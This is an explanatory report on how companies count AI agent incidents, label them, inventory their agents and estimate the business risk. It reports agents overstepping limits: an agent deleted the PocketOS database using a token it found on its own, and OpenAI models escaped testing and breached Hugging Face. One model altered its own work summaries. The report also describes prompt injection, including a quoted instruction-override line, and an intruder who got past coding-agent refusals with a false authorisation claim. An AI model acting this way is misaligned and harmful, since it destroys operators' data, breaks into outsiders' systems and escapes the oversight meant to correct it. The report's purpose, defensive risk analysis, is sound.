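# Tracking Security Incidents Caused by AI Agents and Estimating Their Business Risk

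## What agent incidents are and why companies try to price them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results, with little or no step-by-step human approval. Companies let agents query databases, run code, answer customers and make payments. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's action, or an attack on an agent, harms a real person or organization or breaches security. Security teams have to find these incidents, work out what caused them and estimate what future ones could cost. A deletion at a small software firm in April 2026 shows why this work is hard.

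### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which those businesses depended on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

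The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete production storage. A single request deleted the volume and the backups stored in it in nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

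The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system also kept billing some newer clients who were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

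On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab for Railway, confirmed that the customer had all its data again. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who don't set up their own, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. The company has since delayed all deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

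The two sides disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and Abdelwahab describes nothing that limits what it can do there except a separate login scheme for third-party apps.

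An estimate made on Saturday would have included the permanent loss of three months of records. By Monday, the loss had shrunk to an outage of more than 30 hours and a great deal of manual work. Some accounts still reflect the earlier assessment. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss", and Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes the deletion but not the recovery. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gave a monetary estimate of the damage.

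### How an agent acts, and how an attacker can steer it

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to tools. Each action an agent takes through another system is a tool call, such as a database query, a payment, or a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent's bad answer can be a tool call, so the harm may be done before anybody reads it.

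*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents also work towards goals, whereas older systems carried out single tasks. A goal takes many steps, which the person who sets it does not spell out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made changes nobody intended and left the machine unusable.

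What an agent can damage depends largely on its credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to another system that a request has permission. Railway's system handled the PocketOS agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script, because the token was valid. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action comes from a trusted account. A team counting incidents would miss an attack like this because it looks like normal business.

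A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one session. Investigators need it because the harmful step often makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. At PocketOS, the deletion request alone would show only that a valid token was used to delete a volume. The earlier steps show that the agent was working on a staging task, hit a credential problem and searched through unrelated files. Crane later asked the agent why it had acted, and it produced what he called a written confession, which listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The logged request is better evidence than this text, which Crane treats as testimony. A language model generated the text after the event, in reply to a question that presupposed fault, and it may be no more than a plausible story.

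In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows the instructions in that text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text. It predicts what should come next from all of it and does not mark one part as instructions and the other as data.

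David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack completely, because a database can keep the user's text separate from the command. A language model has no such separation. Filters that look for known phrases also fail, because an attacker can always reword. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should plan for a worst case in which an attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. If that is right, some risk remains after every sensible precaution, and a company has to decide how much of it to accept.

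### Three kinds of event under one name

People use "agent incident" for three different things. In the first, an attacker turns a company's own agent against it, usually through prompt injection or a compromised tool. In the second, an agent does damage without an attacker, as happened at PocketOS. In the third, an attacker uses their own agent to break into someone else's systems.

There is plenty of evidence that attackers are trying to hijack AI agents, though it mostly concerns attempts. Researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found planted instructions on real web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). One page contained a complete PayPal transaction, with steps for any agent able to make payments. Google used data from two to three billion crawled pages a month and found that malicious cases rose by 32%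 between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. By August, criminals were developing tools for these attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Some planted prompts come from legitimate companies. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts seeking local data and operating instructions as an anti-abuse measure, and has said it will stop. These findings don't show how often agents followed planted instructions or how much that cost.

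Damage without an attacker is better documented, perhaps because the victims notice. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a software development platform, wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Much smaller cases also count as incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about an assistant in Australia that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 92 public records of failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of which harmed a real party.

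The clearest example of an attacker using their own agent comes from OALABS, a malware research group that obtained an intruder's working folder, including its session logs. The intruder had little skill and typed vague, misspelled requests into two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, over more than 1,000 sessions. Both tools refused some requests, but the intruder got past the refusals by claiming to be running an authorised security test. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the intruder broke into at least 14 companies. There is no sign that the intruder made any money from the attacks.

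For a company estimating its risk, the important difference is what makes incidents more frequent. Hijackings and unprompted damage both depend on how many agents the company runs and what those agents can reach. A break-in by somebody else's agent can happen to a company that runs none, and the company relies on the defences it already has against human intruders. NIST made a similar distinction in its request, which covers attacks on agents and harm from uncompromised models but excludes the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

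Some events don't fit neatly into one of these categories. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an engineer who followed an agent's flawed advice and exposed internal data to unauthorised colleagues for over two hours. In that case the engineer, not the agent, took the harmful step. According to The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026), models belonging to Meta and Google each got into three outside companies' systems without a criminal directing them. For the developer, this is an agent causing damage without an attacker, but for the affected company it is an intrusion. A team needs formal rules for counting such cases before it can put them in a table.

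### Frequency, size and the people who need the figure

Business risk here has two parts, loss frequency and loss size. Loss frequency is the expected number of loss-causing incidents per year. Loss size is how much money one incident costs the company. Multiplying the frequency by the average size gives the average loss per year.

That average doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Suppose one firm loses $50,000 every year and another loses $5 million once in a hundred years. Both average $50,000 a year, but the first firm can budget for its loss, while the second may not survive its bad year. Analysts therefore also estimate the probability that a year's losses will exceed each of several amounts. The resulting graph or table is called a loss exceedance curve.

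The PocketOS incident gives an analyst some idea of how large the losses from an agent incident can be, since it led to an outage, emergency work for customers and a call to lawyers. It is almost no help in estimating how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many other agents came across a token with excessive permissions that week and didn't use it.

A security chief needs the estimate to choose between controls, for instance to decide whether tokens with narrower permissions are worth the engineering time. Boards need it to decide how much loss the company will accept and to weigh agents against other risks competing for the same money. Insurers need it to set a price, but they also need to know what they are covering. Cyber policies tend to be written for attacks by an intruder, so it is unclear whether one would pay for a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

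Regulators, by contrast, are concerned with harm to people outside the company. As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, although amendments have delayed the main requirements for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Regulators cannot assess harm to outsiders from a company's loss figure, but the records behind that figure may help them do so.

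### The example company

The example company is an invented firm. Its security team estimates that it has 120 agents, which run 10,000 sessions a year in which they can change or delete data. Both numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

The 10,000 sessions are the company's exposure to a deletion like the one at PocketOS, meaning the activity in which one could occur. If one session in 10,000 caused a loss, the company should expect one loss a year. If the rate were one in 100,000, it should expect one every ten years. The annual cost differs tenfold between those rates, and the company can't tell from a single famous case which is closer to the truth. The exposure figure is also uncertain, because the true number of sessions is higher if the team missed some agents. Read-only sessions can still leak data, so an estimate for leaks needs a different count.

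These weaknesses determine the order of the work. The company first has to define what counts as an incident and find the agents it runs, including any its security team does not know about. It has to record what those agents do so that there is evidence to examine when something goes wrong, and then explain each incident well enough to tell a hijacked agent from a badly configured one. It can then count its own and other companies' incidents and estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Last, it has to decide which controls to buy, what to insure and how much risk to keep.

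## Deciding what counts as one incident

Two security teams can report very different totals for the same events because they count by different rules. Kumar and colleagues labelled the 487 records in their Agent Incident Registry so that users can apply such rules themselves. The table adds one rule at a time.

| What the team counts | Records |
|---|---|
| Everything in the registry | 487 |
| Only events that harmed a real party | 184 |
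| Of those, only events in which the agent itself acted | 124 |
| Of those, only agents that run on generative AI | 81 |
| Of those, only events that no adversary triggered | 34 |

The generative AI rule excludes physical machines, such as vehicles, that steer themselves with other kinds of AI. All five totals depend on what people chose to publish, so none of them measures how often agents fail.

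### Harm, action, attackers and near misses

The rule about harm removes the most records. The registry treats harm as realized only if a real party suffered a real consequence, so a researcher's successful attack on a live product normally counts as a demonstrated vulnerability. If the attack does have such a consequence, it counts as realized harm even though a researcher caused it. Kumar and colleagues apply this to a research demonstration that ran code on the computers of 16 users who had not agreed to take part. According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the project's public site, most public incident lists mix the two categories. A company that mixes them in its own records will overstate its loss history. It can avoid this by keeping demonstrated vulnerabilities in a separate list of things to fix.

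The registry also separates events by who took the harmful step. The agent acted in 380 records. In 69 the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on its output, like the Meta engineer who followed an agent's bad advice. It can be hard to decide who acted. Pustozerova and colleagues, for example, describe a case in which an agent writes code that exposes private data and a person presses "approve" and deploys it. In the registry, the label for who acted is open to debate in 113 records, nearly a quarter. One usable test is the registry's rule for content that a system fetches automatically, under which the agent acted if no human choice came between its request and the consequence. By that test the person who pressed "approve" acted, but a team should still record that an agent wrote the code, especially if its staff approve hundreds of requests a day without reading them.

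Whether there was an attacker affects which controls would help. Of the 81 harmful events in the table's fourth row, 34 had no adversary, 44 were attacks or misuse observed in the wild, and three came to light through research or vulnerability reports. A team also needs an "unknown" option, because a hijacked agent can look like one that made a mistake until somebody reads the trace and finds the planted text.

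A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as a design choice. Recording near misses gives a company more to learn from when it has had very few losses. But including them in the incident total would make that total depend on how hard the company looks for them. If the example company starts logging every deletion that a reviewer refuses, its near-miss count will jump even though its agents are behaving as before. It should therefore record near misses and report them separately.

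### Two definitions and a case that fits neither

Existing definitions settle some of these questions, but they do so differently. In the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The definition lists four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health
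- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls it a hazard. It makes no difference whether anyone attacked the system.

Conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, assumes that a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system and that the system's operator suffers the harm. Its reports therefore focus on the attacker and the weakness, which somebody can then patch. Pustozerova and colleagues trace the difference between safety and security reporting to their aims, since safety work protects outsiders from the AI system and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders.

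An agent that misuses access it was given fits neither definition well. Suppose an agent has permission to read a company's personnel files and copies salaries into a summary for the wrong department. There is no attacker, and there is no software flaw to patch, because the access check worked as the company had configured it and the company operates both the agent and the system that held the data. Under the OECD's definition, the same action by the agent can be classified differently depending on what happens next. If someone deletes the summary before anybody opens it, the event is at most a hazard. When actual harm follows, as at PocketOS, the definition covers the event but doesn't take into account the agent's permissions, which the company most needs to change.

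Instructions from trusted users cause a similar problem. An agent can carry out a dangerous request from an employee who has logged in properly. Pustozerova and colleagues say that whether this is a security incident depends on the threat model, meaning the company's assumptions about who might attack it and how. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by counting any event that harmed a real person or organization or breached security, and recording separately whether there was an attacker and whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

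### When several events are one incident

A team also has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. The registry counts records, regardless of how many articles, victims or downloads each one involves. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates from 17 types of source. They looked for pairs with the same identifier, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, or similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records, and without that step the total would have been 24% higher.

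A campaign gets one record no matter how many victims it has. If someone reports a vulnerability and an attacker later exploits it, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and requires its own assessment of whether anyone was harmed. For example, if a researcher reports a flaw in March and a separate source documents criminals using it against 40 companies in June, the registry would hold two records. Another article about the March report would not add a third.

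This rule prevents publicity from inflating the total, but it counts an event with one victim the same as an event with thousands. A company that follows it should record the number of victims and sessions for each event, because it will need those numbers to estimate costs.

Other registers define an incident differently, and not always consistently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms, groups cases as "variants" under the first reported one if they share its causes, harms and AI system. Its records still differ in breadth, as its *AI agent systems* page shows. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, the editors created three records, one for each model. When Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, they created one. They also used a single record for UK government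 tests in which agents from two developers took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Counting these records would give Anthropic three incidents to Google's one, mostly because of how the editors filed the cases.

### EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victim

In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and documents, send data to an outsider. The attack worked when the user asked Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, even if the user never clicked on it. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities.

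Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody has documented harm to a customer, although the title of a paper about it calls it a "real-world" exploit. The attack worked on a real product, but that is not evidence of a loss. EchoLeak should therefore be counted as a vulnerability but not as realized harm. It still gives a company that uses Copilot reason to check its settings and consider how much a similar leak might cost.

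Even if no victim is documented, someone may have used the flaw without anybody noticing, so a team should be able to revise its records. If evidence of a real theft appeared, the registry's rules would require a second record, and the original would still describe the researchers' demonstration.

### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models got out of the test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had publicly identified the source, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the intrusion reached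 five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped.

Hugging Face would count one incident, the intrusion it suffered and reported to law enforcement. Its own agents did not cause the harm, so the intrusion belongs with its other break-ins and shouldn't raise its estimate of how often those agents fail.

The event OpenAI (2026) reported is harder to count. OpenAI called it a single incident, then added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. Counting each affected service, including Hugging Face, would give five. The models had also accessed a few more accounts during other tests, which would add to the developer's total number of incidents but not to the count for this event.

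OpenAI also changed how it categorized the intrusion. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning behaviour their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks. By 25 September it had notified dozens of outside organizations about unexpected activity by its models. These notices are a poor substitute for an incident count because, as the company explains in WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), a notice doesn't mean a security incident took place. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, OpenAI found that its models had read public information, but it found no sign of a compromise. The same article describes a failed attempt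 to hack an Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI agents, which a team would record as a near miss.

OpenAI's other disclosures also combine many events. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a case in which a model altered summaries that it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 instances and reported them as one case. It cautioned that such reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

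For an insurer, the count depends on the policy. Existing wording may not cover an agent's autonomous acts, according to a commentary published by Mondaq, so an insurer could record no valid claim for an event that both companies call an incident. It could also record several claims for one event if several affected organizations held policies.

Public registers also count the event differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* combines 12 reports in one record, lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, and includes a report that the agent compromised a customer of another technology company, Modal Labs. The OECD's incident monitor has four entries. The first, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classed the event as harm to property. A day later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed it as disruption of critical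 infrastructure. The next, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), added the four other services. In August, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined the event with cases involving Meta and Anthropic.

Automation probably explains much of this. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an early version of the monitor's method, in which language models label news events and the articles about them. If the articles about an event get different labels, the event takes the most common one. Anyone who adds up the entries will count the Hugging Face intrusion four times and the several developers' cases in the last entry only once.

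### Labelling incidents with the OWASP categories

Once a team decides to count an event, it needs a consistent way to describe how the event happened. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The descriptions below are based on the evidence that Kumar and colleagues require before assigning each label.

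| Code | Category | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text or content redirected the agent |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone or something abused credentials, delegated authority or inherited permissions |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A plugin, package, model, dataset or update was hostile or compromised |
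| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code ran where it should not have been able to run |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored material affected the agent's later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone intercepted, faked or altered a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spread to other agents, sessions or workflows |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relied on wrong or deceptive output and took the harmful step |
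| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent behaved harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope |

The categories overlap because they describe mechanisms, and one incident can involve several. At PocketOS, the agent's use of a token from an unrelated file suggests ASI03, and its unrequested deletion suggests ASI10. Someone who thought leaving the token within reach amounted to permission might choose ASI02.

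The registry has 451 records within the scheme's scope, with 964 labels in total, and 350 of those records have more than one label. A chart that adds up the categories would therefore show more than twice as many incidents as there were. Kumar and colleagues list a main label first so that users can count each record once, but they don't treat the labels as a measure of severity or of how common each mechanism is. A company can use the labels to find similar cases and to check which mechanisms its tests have missed.

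### A coding sheet for the example company

Suppose the example company has an agent that deletes duplicate customer records. One night it deletes 400 records that are not duplicates, and the next night it deletes another 250. Staff notice the following morning, when two client firms cannot place orders, and restore all 650 records from a backup by evening. Nobody had approved the individual deletions, and the trace shows no planted instructions. The security team fills in one sheet covering both nights.

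| Question | Possible answers | This event |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent was involved? | Ours, someone else's, unknown | Ours |
| What was the outcome? | Realized harm, demonstrated vulnerability, near miss | Realized harm |
| Who took the harmful step? | Agent acted, agent was the target, person acted on output | Agent acted |
| Was there an attacker? | Yes, none found, unknown | None found |
| Did the agent stay within its permissions? | Yes, no, unknown | Yes |
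| Is this part of an existing record? | Yes if the cause is the same and nobody had fixed it; otherwise no | One record for both nights |
| How far did it reach? | Sessions, victims, items affected | 2 sessions, 2 client firms, 650 records |
| Which OWASP labels apply? | One or more, main label first | ASI02 |
| What is the evidence? | Trace, system log, outside report, testimony | Trace, deletion log, backup log |

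The company has adapted the registry's merge rule to its own operations. The events of both nights count as one incident because the same fault caused them and nobody fixed it in between. If the fault returned after a repair, the team would open a new record, since the repair had failed and the company would have to respond again.

That choice affects the risk estimate. With 10,000 sessions in the year, the company has one incident per 10,000 sessions under its own rule, or two if it counts each night separately. The expected annual loss is the same either way, as long as the team splits the cost between the two nights. If the team assigns the full cost to each night, it doubles the expected annual loss.

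The two methods give different risk estimates even when the cost is split correctly. Suppose such two-night events occur independently, once a year on average, and always cost the same. The chance of losing at least twice that cost in one year is about 26%. If the team models each night as an independent incident, with half the cost and twice the frequency, the chance falls to about 14%. The second model understates the risk of a bad year because it treats the two nights as unrelated, when a single uncorrected fault caused both.

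## Finding the agents a company runs

The first question on the example company's coding sheet is whose agent was involved, and the security team can answer it only from a list of agents. An unregistered agent is one the security team doesn't know is running in the company. When it deletes records, investigators may see only a valid account making permitted requests, and they can't tell whether a person, an ordinary script or an agent was using the account. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), from an industry non-profit, points out that responders need to know what triggered a workflow, which systems it touched and who owns it. If the agent isn't listed, they have to find this out during the incident.

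Harm to outsiders is even harder to trace. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the affected service can see the accounts an agent used and its network traffic, but not the model vendor, session or customer behind it. While Hugging Face was reconstructing its intruder's actions, OpenAI separately discovered odd activity in its own test.

The inventory also supplies the exposure figure, which is the denominator of any incident rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that without this figure, a rising incident count may mean only that people are using AI more or reporting harm more readily.

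An incomplete inventory of agents can make a company's risk estimate too high or too low. Suppose the example company records one harmful deletion in 10,000 sessions, but unregistered agents ran another 2,500 sessions that nobody counted. If the team would have noticed a deletion by any agent, the true rate is one in 12,500, and the company's figure is too high. If deletions by unregistered agents go unnoticed, the rate may be right for the registered agents, but the company's total losses are higher than recorded.

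### A finance agent without an owner

Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* describes a finance agent at an unnamed company, apparently as an illustration. An employee connected the agent to a spend management application, where it reconciled invoices, summarised vendor contracts and flagged unusual payments. The connection used an OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one application use another without a password. The grant stayed active after the employee left, so the agent could still read vendors' bank details, contract terms and internal approval notes, although nobody was responsible for it anymore.

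Comparing the list of access grants with the list of former employees would have caught this. Monitoring for suspicious logins would have missed it because the token was valid, as it was at PocketOS.

Few companies have a formal process for retiring agents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of respondents had one, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these pilots left working credentials behind.

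### Where to look, and what each search misses

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access grants to outside applications | Which applications can reach company accounts, and who approved them | Agents that use keys or an employee's own login |
| Service accounts and keys | Credentials that belong to software instead of a person | Agents that act through an employee's account |
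| Network traffic to model providers | Machines that connect to known AI services | Models that run locally, laptops outside the network, unfamiliar services |
| Processes on employees' machines | Installed products, and agents running during a scan | Agents in the cloud or in virtual machines |
| Agent-platform consoles | Agents that staff built on that platform | Agents built anywhere else |
| Invoices | Teams that pay for models or agent products | Free tools, personal purchases, agents included in other software |

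Counting credentials is an unreliable way to count agents, because five agents that share one key appear as a single entry in a list of keys. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 21% of organizations used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions to govern agents' access. More than 16% of respondents to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Oasis Security did not track when new AI-related identities were created.

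*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that an approved application and an unapproved script look identical in network traffic if both call the same model provider. An agent may also connect through an aggregator, a service that resells many companies' models from one address. Microsoft's discovery tool checks traffic against a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, but it cannot find any that aren't listed. Even when a service is recognised, it may be unclear whether the account is personal or corporate. In a survey by Netskope (2026), 88% of respondents could not tell the two apart.

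Software inventories on employees' machines find installed products, but they can miss a home-made agent, which may be a few dozen lines of code with no installer. Canale and Soulis compared a commercial agent, Claude Code, with a home-made Python agent on one Windows computer. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including installation records, configuration folders and a history of use. The Python agent left two, both of which would disappear when the script stopped: a connection to a model provider and a command shell it had started.

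Rules that look only for agent-like behaviour, such as holding an internet connection and running commands, can also flag ordinary programs such as software installers. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on programs that behaved exactly like agents but talked to a service with no AI in it, and both rules flagged every program. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program is talking to, flagged none of these programs and found all 12 test agents in most runs. It detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. Repeated scanning helps: if scans were independent, eight of them would miss that agent about 4% of the time. A script that runs once a month could still be missed. The test used only one workstation, so these figures are not detection rates for a real company.

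Agents that run in a provider's cloud leave no trace on a laptop, and the platform's console may be the only place that lists them. Checking one console is not enough, because unknown agents turn up in several kinds of systems. Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms (47%), online software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had built (40%).

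Invoices can help find a department that bought its own tool, but they miss a lot of ordinary use because free tools don't generate invoices. In a 2025 global study that Canale and Soulis cite, employees who used AI at work chose free public tools (70%) more often than tools their employer provided (42%). That study covered AI tools in general, so the figures for agents may differ.

Before a team combines these lists, it has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft's endpoint tool counts each combination of user, device and agent type, so a coding assistant on 30 employees' laptops counts as 30 agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for individual instances so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an identifier could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Identifying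 each copy helps with tracing, but an inventory that counted every copy would change size by the hour. The example company counts one agent for each combination of purpose and owner and uses separate identifiers for the copies.

### What companies say they know

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent discovery products, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. In the results, published in April, 68% of respondents reported high visibility into their AI agents and autonomous workflows. But 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT had not known about, and 41% had done so several times.

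If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least half of them gave both answers. This probably often reflects overconfidence, but a company that searches hard will find unknown agents and may then have good reason to trust its list. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the survey question was about agents that respondents had discovered, which were no longer unknown.

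ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents, published a survey in October 2026. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports that 53% of UK security teams had a "full, accurate record" of every agent in production and 24% had found unregistered agents in production, but it doesn't give the UK sample size. ServiceNow's global figures are 57% and 29%, based on more than 3,700 senior decision-makers in 20 countries. Mint's *Majority of Indian firms hit by AI agent incident* reports that 37% of 500 security leaders in India had found unregistered agents.

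The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap between 24% and 82%. ServiceNow asked about agents in production, while the Cloud Security Alliance also counted workflows and did not require them to be in production. Neither figure measures the share of companies that have unregistered agents, because a team that doesn't look for unregistered agents won't find any.

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, published in October, reports a third survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The article names no sponsor, but it quotes an executive from the security company Illumio. Of those surveyed, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. These answers are compatible, because a company can know which database an agent uses without having a record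 of each query.

Surveys with stricter wording produce even lower figures. Only 23% of more than 1,600 leaders surveyed by the security company Rubrik reported full visibility of their agents, and Rubrik's report describes even this as an overestimate, according to ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps*. All these surveys ask people to judge their own knowledge. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor that instead examined customers of its discovery product and found that roughly a third of each organization's AI footprint was visible to its security programme. Those customers may have bought the product because they suspected a problem, so the figure may not apply to other companies.

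### Estimating how many agents are still missing

The example company found 90 agents by checking access grants and 80 by checking network traffic. Sixty agents were on both lists, so it found 90 + 80 − 60 = 110 different agents. It can use capture-recapture to estimate how many it missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population when they cannot catch every animal.

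The access grants include 60 of the 80 agents in the network traffic, or 75%. If they also include 75% of all the company's agents, the 90 agents in the grants put the total at 90 / 0.75 = 120. The two lists together contain 110 different agents, so about ten are on neither. The 95% range for the total is roughly 111 to 128, accounting only for chance.

Matching errors can affect the estimate as much as chance does. If the two lists use different names for five of the shared agents and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 55 and the estimate rises to 131.

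A more serious problem is that some agents are easier than others to find by both methods. A commercial agent that the IT department set up with a proper access grant and a connection through the company network will probably be on both lists, while a home-made script with a borrowed key may be on neither. The 75% then mostly describes the well-governed agents, so the estimate for the whole company is too low. The invented figures below show how large the error can be.

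| Kind of agent | True number | In access grants | In network traffic | On both lists | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well governed | 80 | 70 | 64 | 56 | 2 |
| Poorly governed | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 48 |
| All agents | 160 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The team would see the same 90, 80 and 60 as before and again estimate 120 agents, although 160 were running. The formula gives the right answer within each row, so a company that can sort its agents this way should estimate each group separately. The estimate for poorly governed agents would still be unreliable, because it depends on four matches. With three, it would rise from 80 to 107.

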